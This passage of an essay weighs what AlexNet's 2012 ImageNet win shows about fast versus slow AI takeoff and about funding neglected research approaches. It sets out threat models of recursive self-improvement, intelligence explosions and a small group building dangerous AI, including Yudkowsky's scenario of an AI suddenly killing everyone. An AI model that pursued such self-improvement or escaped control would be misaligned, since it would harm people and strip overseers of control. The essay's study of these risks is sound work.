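| Jump | 3 to 6 years | 3 to 5 years by March 2016, about 10 by 2017 | None against compute, about 2 years in perplexity | 1 or 16 years, depending on whether 2018 began a new trend |
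| Spending | Ordinary | Far more than on any earlier Go program | Over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 | Company team, modest compute |
| Forecasts beforehand | None of this score | Four to ten years away | Loss predicted, abilities mostly not | Mainly recalled afterwards |
| Slope afterwards | About five times as steep until 2014, in logarithms | About seven times as steep until early 2017 | Loss remained predictable | Little room left to improve |

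## What the episode shows about fast and slow takeoff

People who worry about advanced AI often ask how much warning the world will get before AI far exceeds human ability. They call this transition takeoff. In a fast takeoff, an overwhelmingly powerful AI appears abruptly in a world that weaker systems have hardly changed. In a slow takeoff, AI improves continuously and has large effects along the way. AlexNet seems to offer evidence for both, since it won by about ten percentage points but was only three to six years ahead of trend.

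### What counts as slow

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised systems built by many competing groups. Ten years later Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

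Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. If growth in six successive years were 10%, 14%, 19%, 26%, 40% and 100%, the takeoff would count as slow, because output would more than double from the start of the second year to the end of the fifth. Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be something without historical precedent. A reader pointed to two apparent precedents around the time of the agricultural revolution, and Christiano conceded that he had been wrong, although he distrusts the figures.

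A slow takeoff could still be very quick by ordinary standards. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls paths of this kind "continuous, but fast".

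In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says he mainly expects the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He has put the chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario at 10% to 20%.

### Why popular metrics should move smoothly

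The case for gradual progress starts from competition. If an idea would double the performance of something valuable with little effort, and thousands of people are looking for such ideas, somebody has probably found it already. The remaining ideas mostly offer small gains or take a lot of effort to develop. Christiano argues in a published conversation with Yudkowsky that the more people have searched an area, the more confident an observer can be that a large improvement will take a lot of work.

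The argument applies only to things people are trying hard to improve. In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra used early aviation as an example. Christiano would expect the cost per mile of travel to fall smoothly, because a whole industry worked on it, but he would not expect smooth progress in the height a machine could fly, which almost nobody was trying to increase.

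In the same discussion, Shulman appealed to the law of large numbers. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent contributions of the same average size, and each typically differs from that average by as much as the average itself. The year's total will typically be within about 50% of its expected value with four contributions, and within 5% with 400. The calculation fails if a few ideas are worth vastly more than all the others, since a year that includes one of them will stand out however many people are working. Shulman thinks the record of past technologies, including computer science, shows that ideas are not that unequal in value.

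Christiano is also not surprised when a team makes a giant improvement after outspending all earlier efforts on a problem, as DeepMind did with Go. A small team may do the same through luck or talent, but he thinks this becomes less likely as a field grows. He lists AlexNet and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as big wins by groups that were small relative to their fields. He considers the transformer a much smaller win than AlexNet and expects such wins to keep getting smaller.

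He said that a clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in computation would surprise him, and would surprise him more as time went on. He then looked up the original transformer paper during the conversation and concluded that the transformer matched earlier translation programs with about a hundredth of the computation for English to German, and about a tenth for English to French. He called this evidence against his own view, though he wanted to check it.

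Gundlach and colleagues later found that only two changes account for most of the algorithmic progress they could explain since 2012. This makes the example even more awkward, because it looks more like a few large insights than an accumulation of many small ones. However, the benefits of both changes grew with scale, so developers gained them over several years as they built larger models, and the best results could still improve fairly smoothly.

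Shulman connects AlexNet directly to the argument about takeoff. He describes neural networks' move to GPUs as an unusually friendly part of the "tech tree", the branching set of inventions that make other inventions possible. He thinks AI is disproportionately likely to pass any given milestone during such a stretch, but will pass most milestones at other times.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose friendly stretches make up 5% of the time and progress during them is five times as fast, which is about how much ImageNet progress sped up in 2012. For every 95 milestones reached at other times, 25 would then be reached during friendly stretches, or 21% of the total. Somebody who knew only that AI would reach human level one day should therefore put the chance of it happening during a friendly stretch at about 21%, which is roughly four times the share of time those stretches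 take up but still well under half.

Shulman also thinks that an enormous algorithmic leap just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle", and that the speed-up could produce very fast progress without one. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It found no argument that persuaded it to put the chance of a large discontinuity above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, but it considers the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

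### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky thinks the history of bridges and steamships has little to do with AGI. He compares the arrival of AGI to the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." The brothers had built prototypes, but none of them flew 80% slower. Historians could later fit the flight into a long story about transport, but he thinks people at the time could not have used that story to predict it.

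Yudkowsky also cites nuclear reactors, where a tiny change in the design can cause a huge change in the result. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor sets off the next. If every generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to less than one after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, which is only 0.2% higher, they grow to about 22 million. He expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

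Yudkowsky's most important example is that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near the same share of human technological ability. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage, so the weaker versions should already be valuable. Yudkowsky answers that the example is still evidence about what designs are possible. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced many new skills at once, so a small change to an AI might do the same, whatever its developers were aiming for.

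Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, stated the doubt about historical evidence most clearly in the discussion recorded by Christiano and colleagues. He could not see why a world where some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a human scientist on modest hardware should also have more sudden jumps in the length of bridges. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the two were linked because both depend on how easily people can master the principles of the world and how competitive innovation is. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and compared using such evidence to measuring how high various animals could fly, at the dawn of humanity, to estimate whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere.

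Cotra replied to the Wright Flyer example on Christiano's behalf, saying that the equivalent flight has already happened for the kind of AI that will transform the world and that, like the original, it was not immediately a big deal. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic came 16 years after the Wright Flyer's. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released o3, argues more broadly that no particular level of capability marks the arrival of AGI, and that analogies with nuclear weapons have repeatedly led people to wrong predictions about AI.

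AlexNet improved on technology that already worked, whereas the Wright Flyer was the first powered aeroplane to fly. The best program of 2011 got 74% of the contest images right within five guesses, and AlexNet raised this to 84%. Banks had used neural networks to read cheques since the 1990s. If any neural network was comparable to the Wright Flyer, it was probably one of LeCun's early digit readers, whose design took more than twenty years to dominate image recognition.

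Yudkowsky also conceded that the early history of deep learning is "not a history that strongly distinguishes" his view from Christiano's, because the most important insight took time to pay off. He thinks that insight was how to train networks with many layers without the training signal growing out of control or fading away, and that it began with the unsupervised pretraining Hinton's group used. Christiano sees the same development as an accumulation of smaller insights, such as rectified units and the shortcuts between layers in ResNet. AlexNet fits Christiano's description slightly better, since it used rectified units and no pretraining.

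### Predictions that would separate the two views

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky counted surprising results as victories without having predicted them. Yudkowsky thought they could both explain the present equally well, which made it hard to find a bet they would both accept. Their conversations still produced some fairly definite tests.

Christiano said it would count significantly against him if, within the next year, DeepMind matched the best existing translation programs from its sister laboratory, Google Brain, with a tenth of the computation. For Shulman, in Shulman and Yudkowsky, the comparable evidence would be a huge kink in the scores for automated programming or competition mathematics, caused by one group's discovery and not by greater spending. The discovery would need to have a much larger effect than the transformer. AlexNet would pass only part of such a test. One group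 produced it with ordinary spending, but the insights it used came from several places over many years.

Yudkowsky said that training a single model for $50 billion would make the world look a little more like Christiano's, and $10 trillion much more so. He named less evidence that would favor his own view, because he expects the decisive events to come very late. One example he did give was a computer proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before AI had visibly raised economic growth. Christiano gave this about a one-in-three chance and did not find it especially surprising.

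Christiano and Yudkowsky also informally tracked which new results favored whose view. In autumn 2021, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this might falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Two weeks earlier, he had described a different result as an "iota" of evidence for Christiano. A list of such results that both sides had agreed on beforehand would be much stronger evidence than an argument over one famous case from 2012.

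### A kink may be enough

A reader who commented on the published conversations raised an objection that does not depend on a sudden jump in performance. A new idea usually needs a lot of work before it performs well, so its first version may be only slightly better than the existing technology. After that, progress may be much faster than before. If someone discovers such an idea before powerful AI arrives, forecasts based on today's trend will put that arrival far too late, even though no single result was a leap.

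ImageNet supports this objection more than it supports the case for leaps, because the faster progress after 2012 did more than AlexNet's own jump to help programs match a trained person sooner.

Christiano replied to the reader that a new technology is usually worse than the existing one at first and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays much attention to it until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field, people notice its faster progress and start investing in it well before then. Forecasters can plot the two technologies as separate curves and estimate when they will cross. Christiano gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

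The years 2009 to 2012 allow a rough test of this answer, because deep networks overtook older methods in two fields of different commercial importance. Telephone companies and software firms had funded speech recognition for decades. Deep networks started slightly behind the best mixture model on the TIMIT recordings and took the lead in 2010. Microsoft, Google and IBM then invested in them, and in 2011 a deep network recognized speech in telephone calls as accurately as a mixture model trained on far more data. A forecaster who followed the speech results could have seen deep networks catching up.

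In image recognition, which earned much less money at the time, it was harder to see the new method overtaking the old one. Networks trained on GPUs had been getting better at recognizing digits, toys and traffic signs, but nobody had entered one in the ImageNet challenge, so the official scores include no early results in which the new method trails the old one. Anyone who wanted to plot its progress would have had to use results from other tests.

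The comparison favours Christiano, since the field with more money in it had the more visible crossing. But progress in speech recognition also sped up sharply, from about 1% a year between 2000 and 2011 to 16% a year afterwards. Investment did not prevent this, and a forecaster who extended the trend in 2008 would have been badly wrong. Warning signs appeared from 2009 onwards, which gave specialists perhaps two years to revise their forecasts. Christiano's answer is therefore reassuring about the last few years before a crossing, but not about forecasts made a decade ahead. He seems to accept this, since he thinks AI could well look fairly different within 20 years but probably not within five.

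### How crowded was the ImageNet challenge?

Only eleven teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. Hardly any company's income depended on the score. Christiano would expect a jump of a few years' progress in such a contest, and it is weak evidence about metrics that thousands of people are paid to improve.

The answer changes if the field is computer vision as a whole. Hundreds of laboratories worked on recognising objects, and the losing teams used features such as SIFT that the community had refined for years. The Toronto team was tiny by comparison and didn't outspend anyone. If the field is instead large convolutional networks trained on GPUs, it had only a handful of members.

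The reader who raised the objection about kinks had noticed the same difficulty. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if it includes balloons and airships, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes. After almost any breakthrough, someone can describe the work narrowly enough that it had few competitors. If gradualists may choose the description afterwards, no jump can count as evidence against their view.

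They can avoid this by choosing a measure of crowding in advance, most obviously money. Christiano's rule of thumb is that he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost. AlexNet counts as a real surprise under this rule, because two graphics cards and about a year of one student's work led to a company that Google bought for $44 million. However, Christiano allows for a few such cases among the many projects people could have picked, and Google paid much of the price for the three people rather than the network.

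Later contests provide some evidence that crowding matters. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up in a contest of six teams. Two years later, with 36 teams, GoogLeNet made only about 9% fewer errors than Oxford's second-place network. Progress was still fast, but no team was far ahead. The gap may also have shrunk because most teams were by then improving the same published design, whereas AlexNet's competitors in 2012 all used an older one.

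The disagreement about AGI is partly over whether it will be more like the 2012 contest or the 2014 one. In a September exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano pointed out that a surprise on the scale of AlphaGo requires people to neglect the problem beforehand, and he doesn't expect them to neglect powerful AI. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and thought this might reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also thinks many more big ideas remain to be found, but he is less sure that anyone pays researchers to look for them instead of doing work with predictable results.

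### How far AlexNet should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change a person's opinion:

new odds of a fast takeoff = old odds × (chance of the result if takeoff will be fast ÷ chance of the result if it will be slow)

Christiano's probability of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, is a convenient starting point. We have to assume the chances on the right. In the chess record, one point in 34 years stood about four years ahead of trend, so we assume that if takeoff will be slow, a typical test of AI jumps by at least three years' progress in 3% of years. If takeoff will be fast, we assume that leaps are more common in general and that such jumps happen in 9% of years.

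People cite AlexNet because it was the most striking result of its time, not because anyone chose the 2012 ImageNet contest as a test in advance. If someone had, AlexNet's jump would have been three times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view, which would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 33% to 60%. The actual evidence is weaker because a search through many tests and years will probably turn up a jump on either view. The table shows the effect of such a search, assuming the results are independent.

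| Results searched | Chance of at least one jump, slow view | Chance of at least one jump, fast view | Probability of fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test in one year, chosen beforehand | 3% | 9% | 60% |
| Five tests over ten years | 78% | 99% | 39% |
| Ten tests over ten years | 95% | Almost 100% | 34% |

AlexNet belongs in the lower rows, where it raises the probability of a fast takeoff by between one and six percentage points. This assumes that benchmarks would be jumpier in a world headed for a fast takeoff. If Yudkowsky is right that the arrival of AGI is separate from ordinary trends, the jump was equally likely on both views and should not change the probability. If there is an even chance that he is right, the 39% in the middle row falls to 36%. The same argument that lets him dismiss evidence of smooth trends also prevents him from using AlexNet, AlphaGo or any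 other leap as evidence for his view. He says he discusses such cases partly to meet his opponents on their own terms.

The size of the jump can even be evidence against a fast takeoff. People who expect leaps should assign more probability to very large ones, but the best-known AI result of the period was three to six years ahead of trend, not thirty. Suppose the largest jump in a decade has a 60% chance of being between three and ten years on the slow view, but only a 50% chance on the fast view, because larger jumps are more likely on that view. This result then lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 33% to 29%.

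All these figures are invented except the starting point and the chess record, and different assumptions would give different answers. The effect would be larger if one of the views made a jump of a few years very unlikely, but neither does. Christiano describes AlphaGo's jump as "a few years" and finds it compatible with his view, and Shulman rules out only jumps as drastic as ten years of gains in a single year. Yudkowsky's view allows jumps of a few years but doesn't require them. The doubt about AlexNet's one-year baseline weakens the evidence further.

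### AI that speeds up AI research

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that people often treat as one: that AGI will emerge suddenly, and that its arrival will have an explosive aftermath. AlexNet provides slight evidence about sudden emergence. It provides almost no evidence about the aftermath, because a program that labels photographs cannot help design a better one, and people at Google, Oxford and Microsoft designed AlexNet's successors.

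Christiano expects AI to take over this work gradually. At some point it will make AI research advance twice as fast, even after accounting for the remaining bottlenecks. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If this halving continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. Physical limits would interfere long before that, but even the first few doublings would be extremely fast.

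He still calls this continuous, because he expects AI's contribution to overtake that of human researchers when the two are about equal. At that point, AI would take something like a year, not ten seconds, to become twice as capable. He also expects some AI to be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this sequence but thinks the interval might be a month or even an hour, since a very small difference in design can change feedback from fading to explosive, as in a nuclear reactor.

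Shulman thinks algorithms improve gradually, but he still expects the final stage of takeoff to be very fast. He thinks AI of broadly human level would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, although weaker systems would already have created a lot of economic value. An argument for a gentle takeoff based on AlexNet's moderate jump would therefore not address most of what worries him.

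Success on ImageNet after 2012 did contribute to further progress in a weak sense, by attracting people and money. But the yearly reduction in the natural logarithm of the error rate rose only from 0.45 in 2012 to 0.63 in 2015. If the pace had doubled every year, the 2015 reduction would have been 3.6, enough to remove 97% of the remaining errors. The contest is therefore an example of a faster steady rate, which forecasters can extend once they have noticed it, rather than a rate that keeps rising because of its own results.

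Self-improving AI may also have an overhang, as neural networks did with GPUs before 2012. Christiano says a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly begin. The AI's unused ability would be the overhang. But AlexNet did not help design the next generation of GPUs, whereas an AI that researchers had held back from their own work could start improving its successor on the first day they used it.

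## What the episode shows about neglected approaches

People also cite the 2012 contest when they argue about which ideas deserve attention. Their argument does not depend on how far AlexNet was ahead of trend:

1. Most experts dismissed neural networks.
2. A few groups kept working on them anyway.
3. The dismissed approach won.
4. Approaches that experts dismiss today therefore deserve more weight than experts give them.

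The first three steps are claims about history, while the fourth is a general rule based on one case.

### What people use the argument for

One use of the episode is to warn that dangerous AI may come from an unexpected method or a small group. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that language models will ever do everything a world-changing AI would need to do. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he points out that AI looked wildly different 10 or 20 years earlier. He thinks another 10 or 20 years would be enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that do not exist yet. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau", because language models may keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, while staying bad at others that matter more.

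Byrnes has since described the method he expects, which would resemble the learning algorithm of the human cortex and might need only about one gaming GPU to train. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, reaching superhuman ability would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. Rules that cover only the largest data centres would do little to stop such a project. Byrnes relies mainly on the brain as proof that a better algorithm exists, but AlexNet, which a student trained on two gaming GPUs, is a precedent for his scenario.

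The episode also serves as a warning that today's leading method may be overtaken. In his essay for Understanding AI, Timothy Lee writes that AI companies seem to have learned from AlexNet to train huge models on vast datasets. He wonders whether they should have learned not to become "too wedded to conventional wisdom". Lee thought in 2024 that larger models might stop bringing progress within a few years. If that happens, he writes, the field will need "a new generation of stubborn nonconformists". By September 2026 the best scores on Epoch AI's index were still rising at about the same pace as before.

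In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini describes a gloomier version, which he says he used to believe. Researchers once had high hopes for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, but those "went nowhere", so deep networks might do the same.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander, puts rough odds on a change of method. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. One formula that gives his figures is:

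chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (age of the current method + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gave a chance of 3/(9+3), or 25%, of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance was about 25% within five years. But the rule would have been little help before AlexNet. The previous milestone on Alexander's list dates from 1967, so in 2009 the rule would have given only a 7% chance of a successor by 2012.

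The third use concerns research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AE Studio, a company that works on what it calls neglected approaches, complains that talent and money go to a handful of popular agendas. It wants to take "many shots on goal", each with perhaps a small chance of success, and provides engineers and computing power so that researchers can test their ideas quickly. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on this agenda.

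### How neglected were neural networks?

Hinton had institutional support for most of the years when neural networks were neglected. Sandusky (2024) writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that Hinton joined the first programme of the Canadian research institute CIFAR in 1987, and that Canada's science and engineering research council also supported him. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Andrew Ng were among its early members. A summer school followed in 2005, with 28 participants chosen by competition.

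CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* dates the programme's first renewal to 2008, before Hinton's group had its GPU results in speech. The renewal may not show early confidence in the programme, because Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR renews most of its programmes at least once.

The sums were modest. CIFAR's budget for its core activities, which include all its research programmes, was about $21 million a year, according to a 2022 evaluation by the Government of Canada. If 12 programmes (an assumed number) had shared all of it equally, each would have received $1.75 million a year. The neural programme may have had much less in 2004.

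The aim of the CIFAR proposal Sandusky quotes was to discover how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, the programme's members included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists. AlexNet, which won with labelled photographs, gaming chips and a training method from the 1980s, was not much like what CIFAR had set out to support. But the programme kept a community of researchers together, and some of them later found a use for neural networks that the proposal had not described.

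When AlexNet won, deep networks were still neglected in computer vision but no longer in speech recognition, where Microsoft, Google and IBM were already working on them.

Even in vision, researchers neglected neural networks more because they dismissed them than because they hadn't heard of them. In a comment below Lee's essay, a reader who spent over 30 years in areas related to symbolic AI recalls never thinking that neural networks could do more than recognise characters, a task he knew they did well.

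By 2008 neural networks had two decades of published research behind them, professors at good universities working on them, some steady funding and a commercial product that read cheques. Very few ideas that experts dismiss have all of these, so neural networks are at most a guide to unpopular ideas with a similar record, not to everything outside the mainstream.

### Picking the winner in 2008

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce surprises, so his writing from before 2012 is a small test of whether people who expect surprises can tell which idea will cause one. In November 2008 he published a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about the rivalry between logical AI and neural networks. He was tired of hearing neural networks called the "new revolutionary idea in AI" when their supporters had been promoting them for decades. He apparently saw neural networks as a cliché in the same autumn that Lee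 saw them as a backwater.

Yudkowsky granted that backpropagation worked well on many practical problems and involved deeper mathematics than logical AI did. He also wrote that neural networks' failure to produce real AI in 30 years did not justify any particular conclusion about them. People still argue over what he expected. His defenders say he mainly worried that nobody could understand or control such networks, and that he was wrong only about the timing. Given his posts, his critics find it hard to believe he thought neural networks would succeed. Either way, he did not identify them as the likely source of the next surprise.

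One of his defenders recalls that neural networks were so unimpressive in 2008 that nearly everyone who looked at them thought success was far away. He names Shane Legg as the exception. Legg got the timing roughly right but was partly wrong about the reason. By the defender's account, Legg was counting on discoveries about the brain as well as on faster computers, and the field later abandoned most of the methods that those discoveries inspired.

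The 2008 post also contains a good argument against the fourth step. Yudkowsky imagines someone saying that AI technique number 283 has failed for years, so everybody should adopt technique number 420. A listener could ask about technique number 59,832. The failure of one method does not show which of the others will work, and it seems to do so only if people pretend there are just two methods.

In 2008, the weaknesses of hand-designed features supported every alternative to them equally. Likewise, if language models stall, that alone will not favour brain-like algorithms over other approaches. Byrnes has a separate reason for his choice, since human brains can already do what he thinks language models cannot. But people had long made a similar case for neural networks, because the brain is one. That gave them some reason to expect success eventually, but they could not tell from it when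 success would come or which of many designs to build.

### The approaches that did not win

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging from successes alone because the failures have been forgotten. It is hard to avoid here because few people write histories of ideas that stayed neglected, and researchers have little reason to publicize failures. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post complains that physicists can win a Nobel Prize for showing where a popular theory fails, while neural network researchers keep quiet about the patterns their networks cannot learn.

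Several other unfashionable programmes were under way during the same years. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and his team was still adding to it decades later. Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build software modelled on the cortex. Both programmes had determined leaders who thought the rest of the field was on the wrong track, but neither produced the leading method in speech, vision or language.

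Capsule networks are an even better comparison because Hinton backed them too. He argued for them in 2011, when he thought convolutional networks were misguided, and they have not replaced convolutional networks. Someone who trusted the field's most famous nonconformist in 2011 could have rejected the design that won a year later. Both cases involved persistence and independence of mind, so those traits cannot explain why only one succeeded.

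Failed approaches are hard to count fairly, partly because no one can say when an approach has failed for good. After AlexNet, learning from unlabelled photographs looked like a mistake, but language models later learned from huge amounts of unlabelled text. A researcher counting failures in 2005 would probably have included neural networks.

Much depends on the number of approaches. Suppose a field has 100 approaches, and experts back five and dismiss the other 95. One of the 100 will be the leading method in 15 years.

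| | Backed by experts | Dismissed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approaches | 5 | 95 |
| Chance that one of them will lead | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a given one will lead | 12% | 0.42% |

Experts in this field are wrong 40% of the time about where the next leading method will come from, which is a poor record. Yet each approach they back is about 28 times as likely to produce that method as each one they dismiss. Someone who could pick out dismissed approaches with five times the usual chance of success would still see 98% of them fail.

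Lee's warning depends only on the 40% figure, because he does not say which idea will replace today's methods. Anyone who promotes a particular idea needs to start from 0.42% and give reasons to raise it. "They said the same about neural networks" is not such a reason, because promoters of the other 94 ideas can say it too.

The 2012 success also provides little evidence about whether dismissed ideas have a 40% chance of winning. If one dismissed idea in each of ten fields had that chance, at least one win would be almost certain. With a 10% chance each, the probability of at least one win would still be 65%. So even if experts were usually right, there would probably be a famous story like AlexNet's. Estimating the real rate would require listing the approaches that experts dismissed in, say, 2000, without using knowledge of what happened later, and then checking what became of all of them.

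### Cheap bets at low odds

Funders can accept all this and still back neglected ideas, because a bet can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. With a 0.42% chance of success, a $1 million grant pays for itself on average if success is worth more than about $240 million. CIFAR supported several programmes and did not need to know in 2004 which would matter most. The neural one became what Research Money calls CIFAR's "most notable success".

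The calculation should count only what the grant changes. Suppose a new method would bring benefits of $500 million a year. If the grant brings the method forward by two years, success is worth $1 billion, and at those odds the grant is worth $4.2 million on average. If another group would have found the method a month later, the grant is worth less than $200,000. A grant may make more difference when it funds a neglected idea that works, because an idea with few other people working on it would probably take longer to arrive without the grant. Being ignored by experts does not make an idea more likely to work.

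Individual researchers are in a weaker position than funders because they can make only a few such bets in a career. Li writes in her memoir that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" while it built ImageNet. Advice to be a stubborn nonconformist may therefore help a field even if it harms most of the people who follow it.

AE Studio's approach also depends on how independent its bets are. If 20 ideas each have an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 33%. But suppose all 20 rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each idea has an independent 20% chance of working. Each idea still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 10%. Twenty unpopular alignment ideas could easily share an assumption, such as that results from small models will hold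 for much larger ones.

AE Studio says in a job advertisement that its strategy was "previously validated" in its work on brain-computer interfaces. Like AlexNet's, that success was in one field, and a funder can learn little from it without knowing how many ideas the company tried there.

Failed bets can also do harm. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio's agenda, supports making many bets but recommends limiting the damage each can do. If each of 20 independent bets has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one will is 18%. The reply recommends asking whether progress on an idea might make matters worse, as well as how neglected and how promising the idea is. This concern applies particularly to AE Studio because the company looks for methods that make a model both more capable and better aligned, reasoning that developers will keep such methods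 as they improve their models. If the safety half of such a method fails, the company may have helped to make AI more capable but no safer.

### How long a small group stays alone

A neglected approach usually stops being neglected once it works. Hinton and his colleagues worked for many years with little outside interest, but companies took up their work within about two years of their first speech results and within months of AlexNet.

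Alexander thinks the response would be even faster now. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, but he says developers spent most of those five years building up to larger models. AI companies already have the computers to train a promising new design at full scale. He expects them to avoid risky alternatives while language models keep improving, but to turn to the ideas they already have "lying around" within months if progress stalls. An approach could therefore remain neglected for years because the leading method is doing well, and then attract several rich companies at once.

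This makes it less likely that a small group could develop dangerous AI alone, but it does not fully answer Byrnes. He thinks a new method could go from seeming irrelevant to being far beyond human ability in two years or less, possibly in a single training run. Attention that came after a year or two would be too late. If the method also ran on cheap hardware, wider attention could make things worse, because he expects that tens of thousands of groups could copy it. He therefore wants safety researchers to prepare while the method still looks unimportant, which means they have to guess correctly what it will be.

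Image recognition progressed much more slowly than that. AlexNet came three years after Krizhevsky's first GPU-trained convolutional network, and programs took another three years to match a trained person on ImageNet. Byrnes could reply that those networks needed large amounts of data and computing power, whereas he expects a brain-like algorithm to need far less of both. But in that case AlexNet is a poor precedent for the most alarming part of his forecast. A small team did win with an unpopular method, but other groups had already published similar results, and the team used a million photographs that someone else had paid to label.
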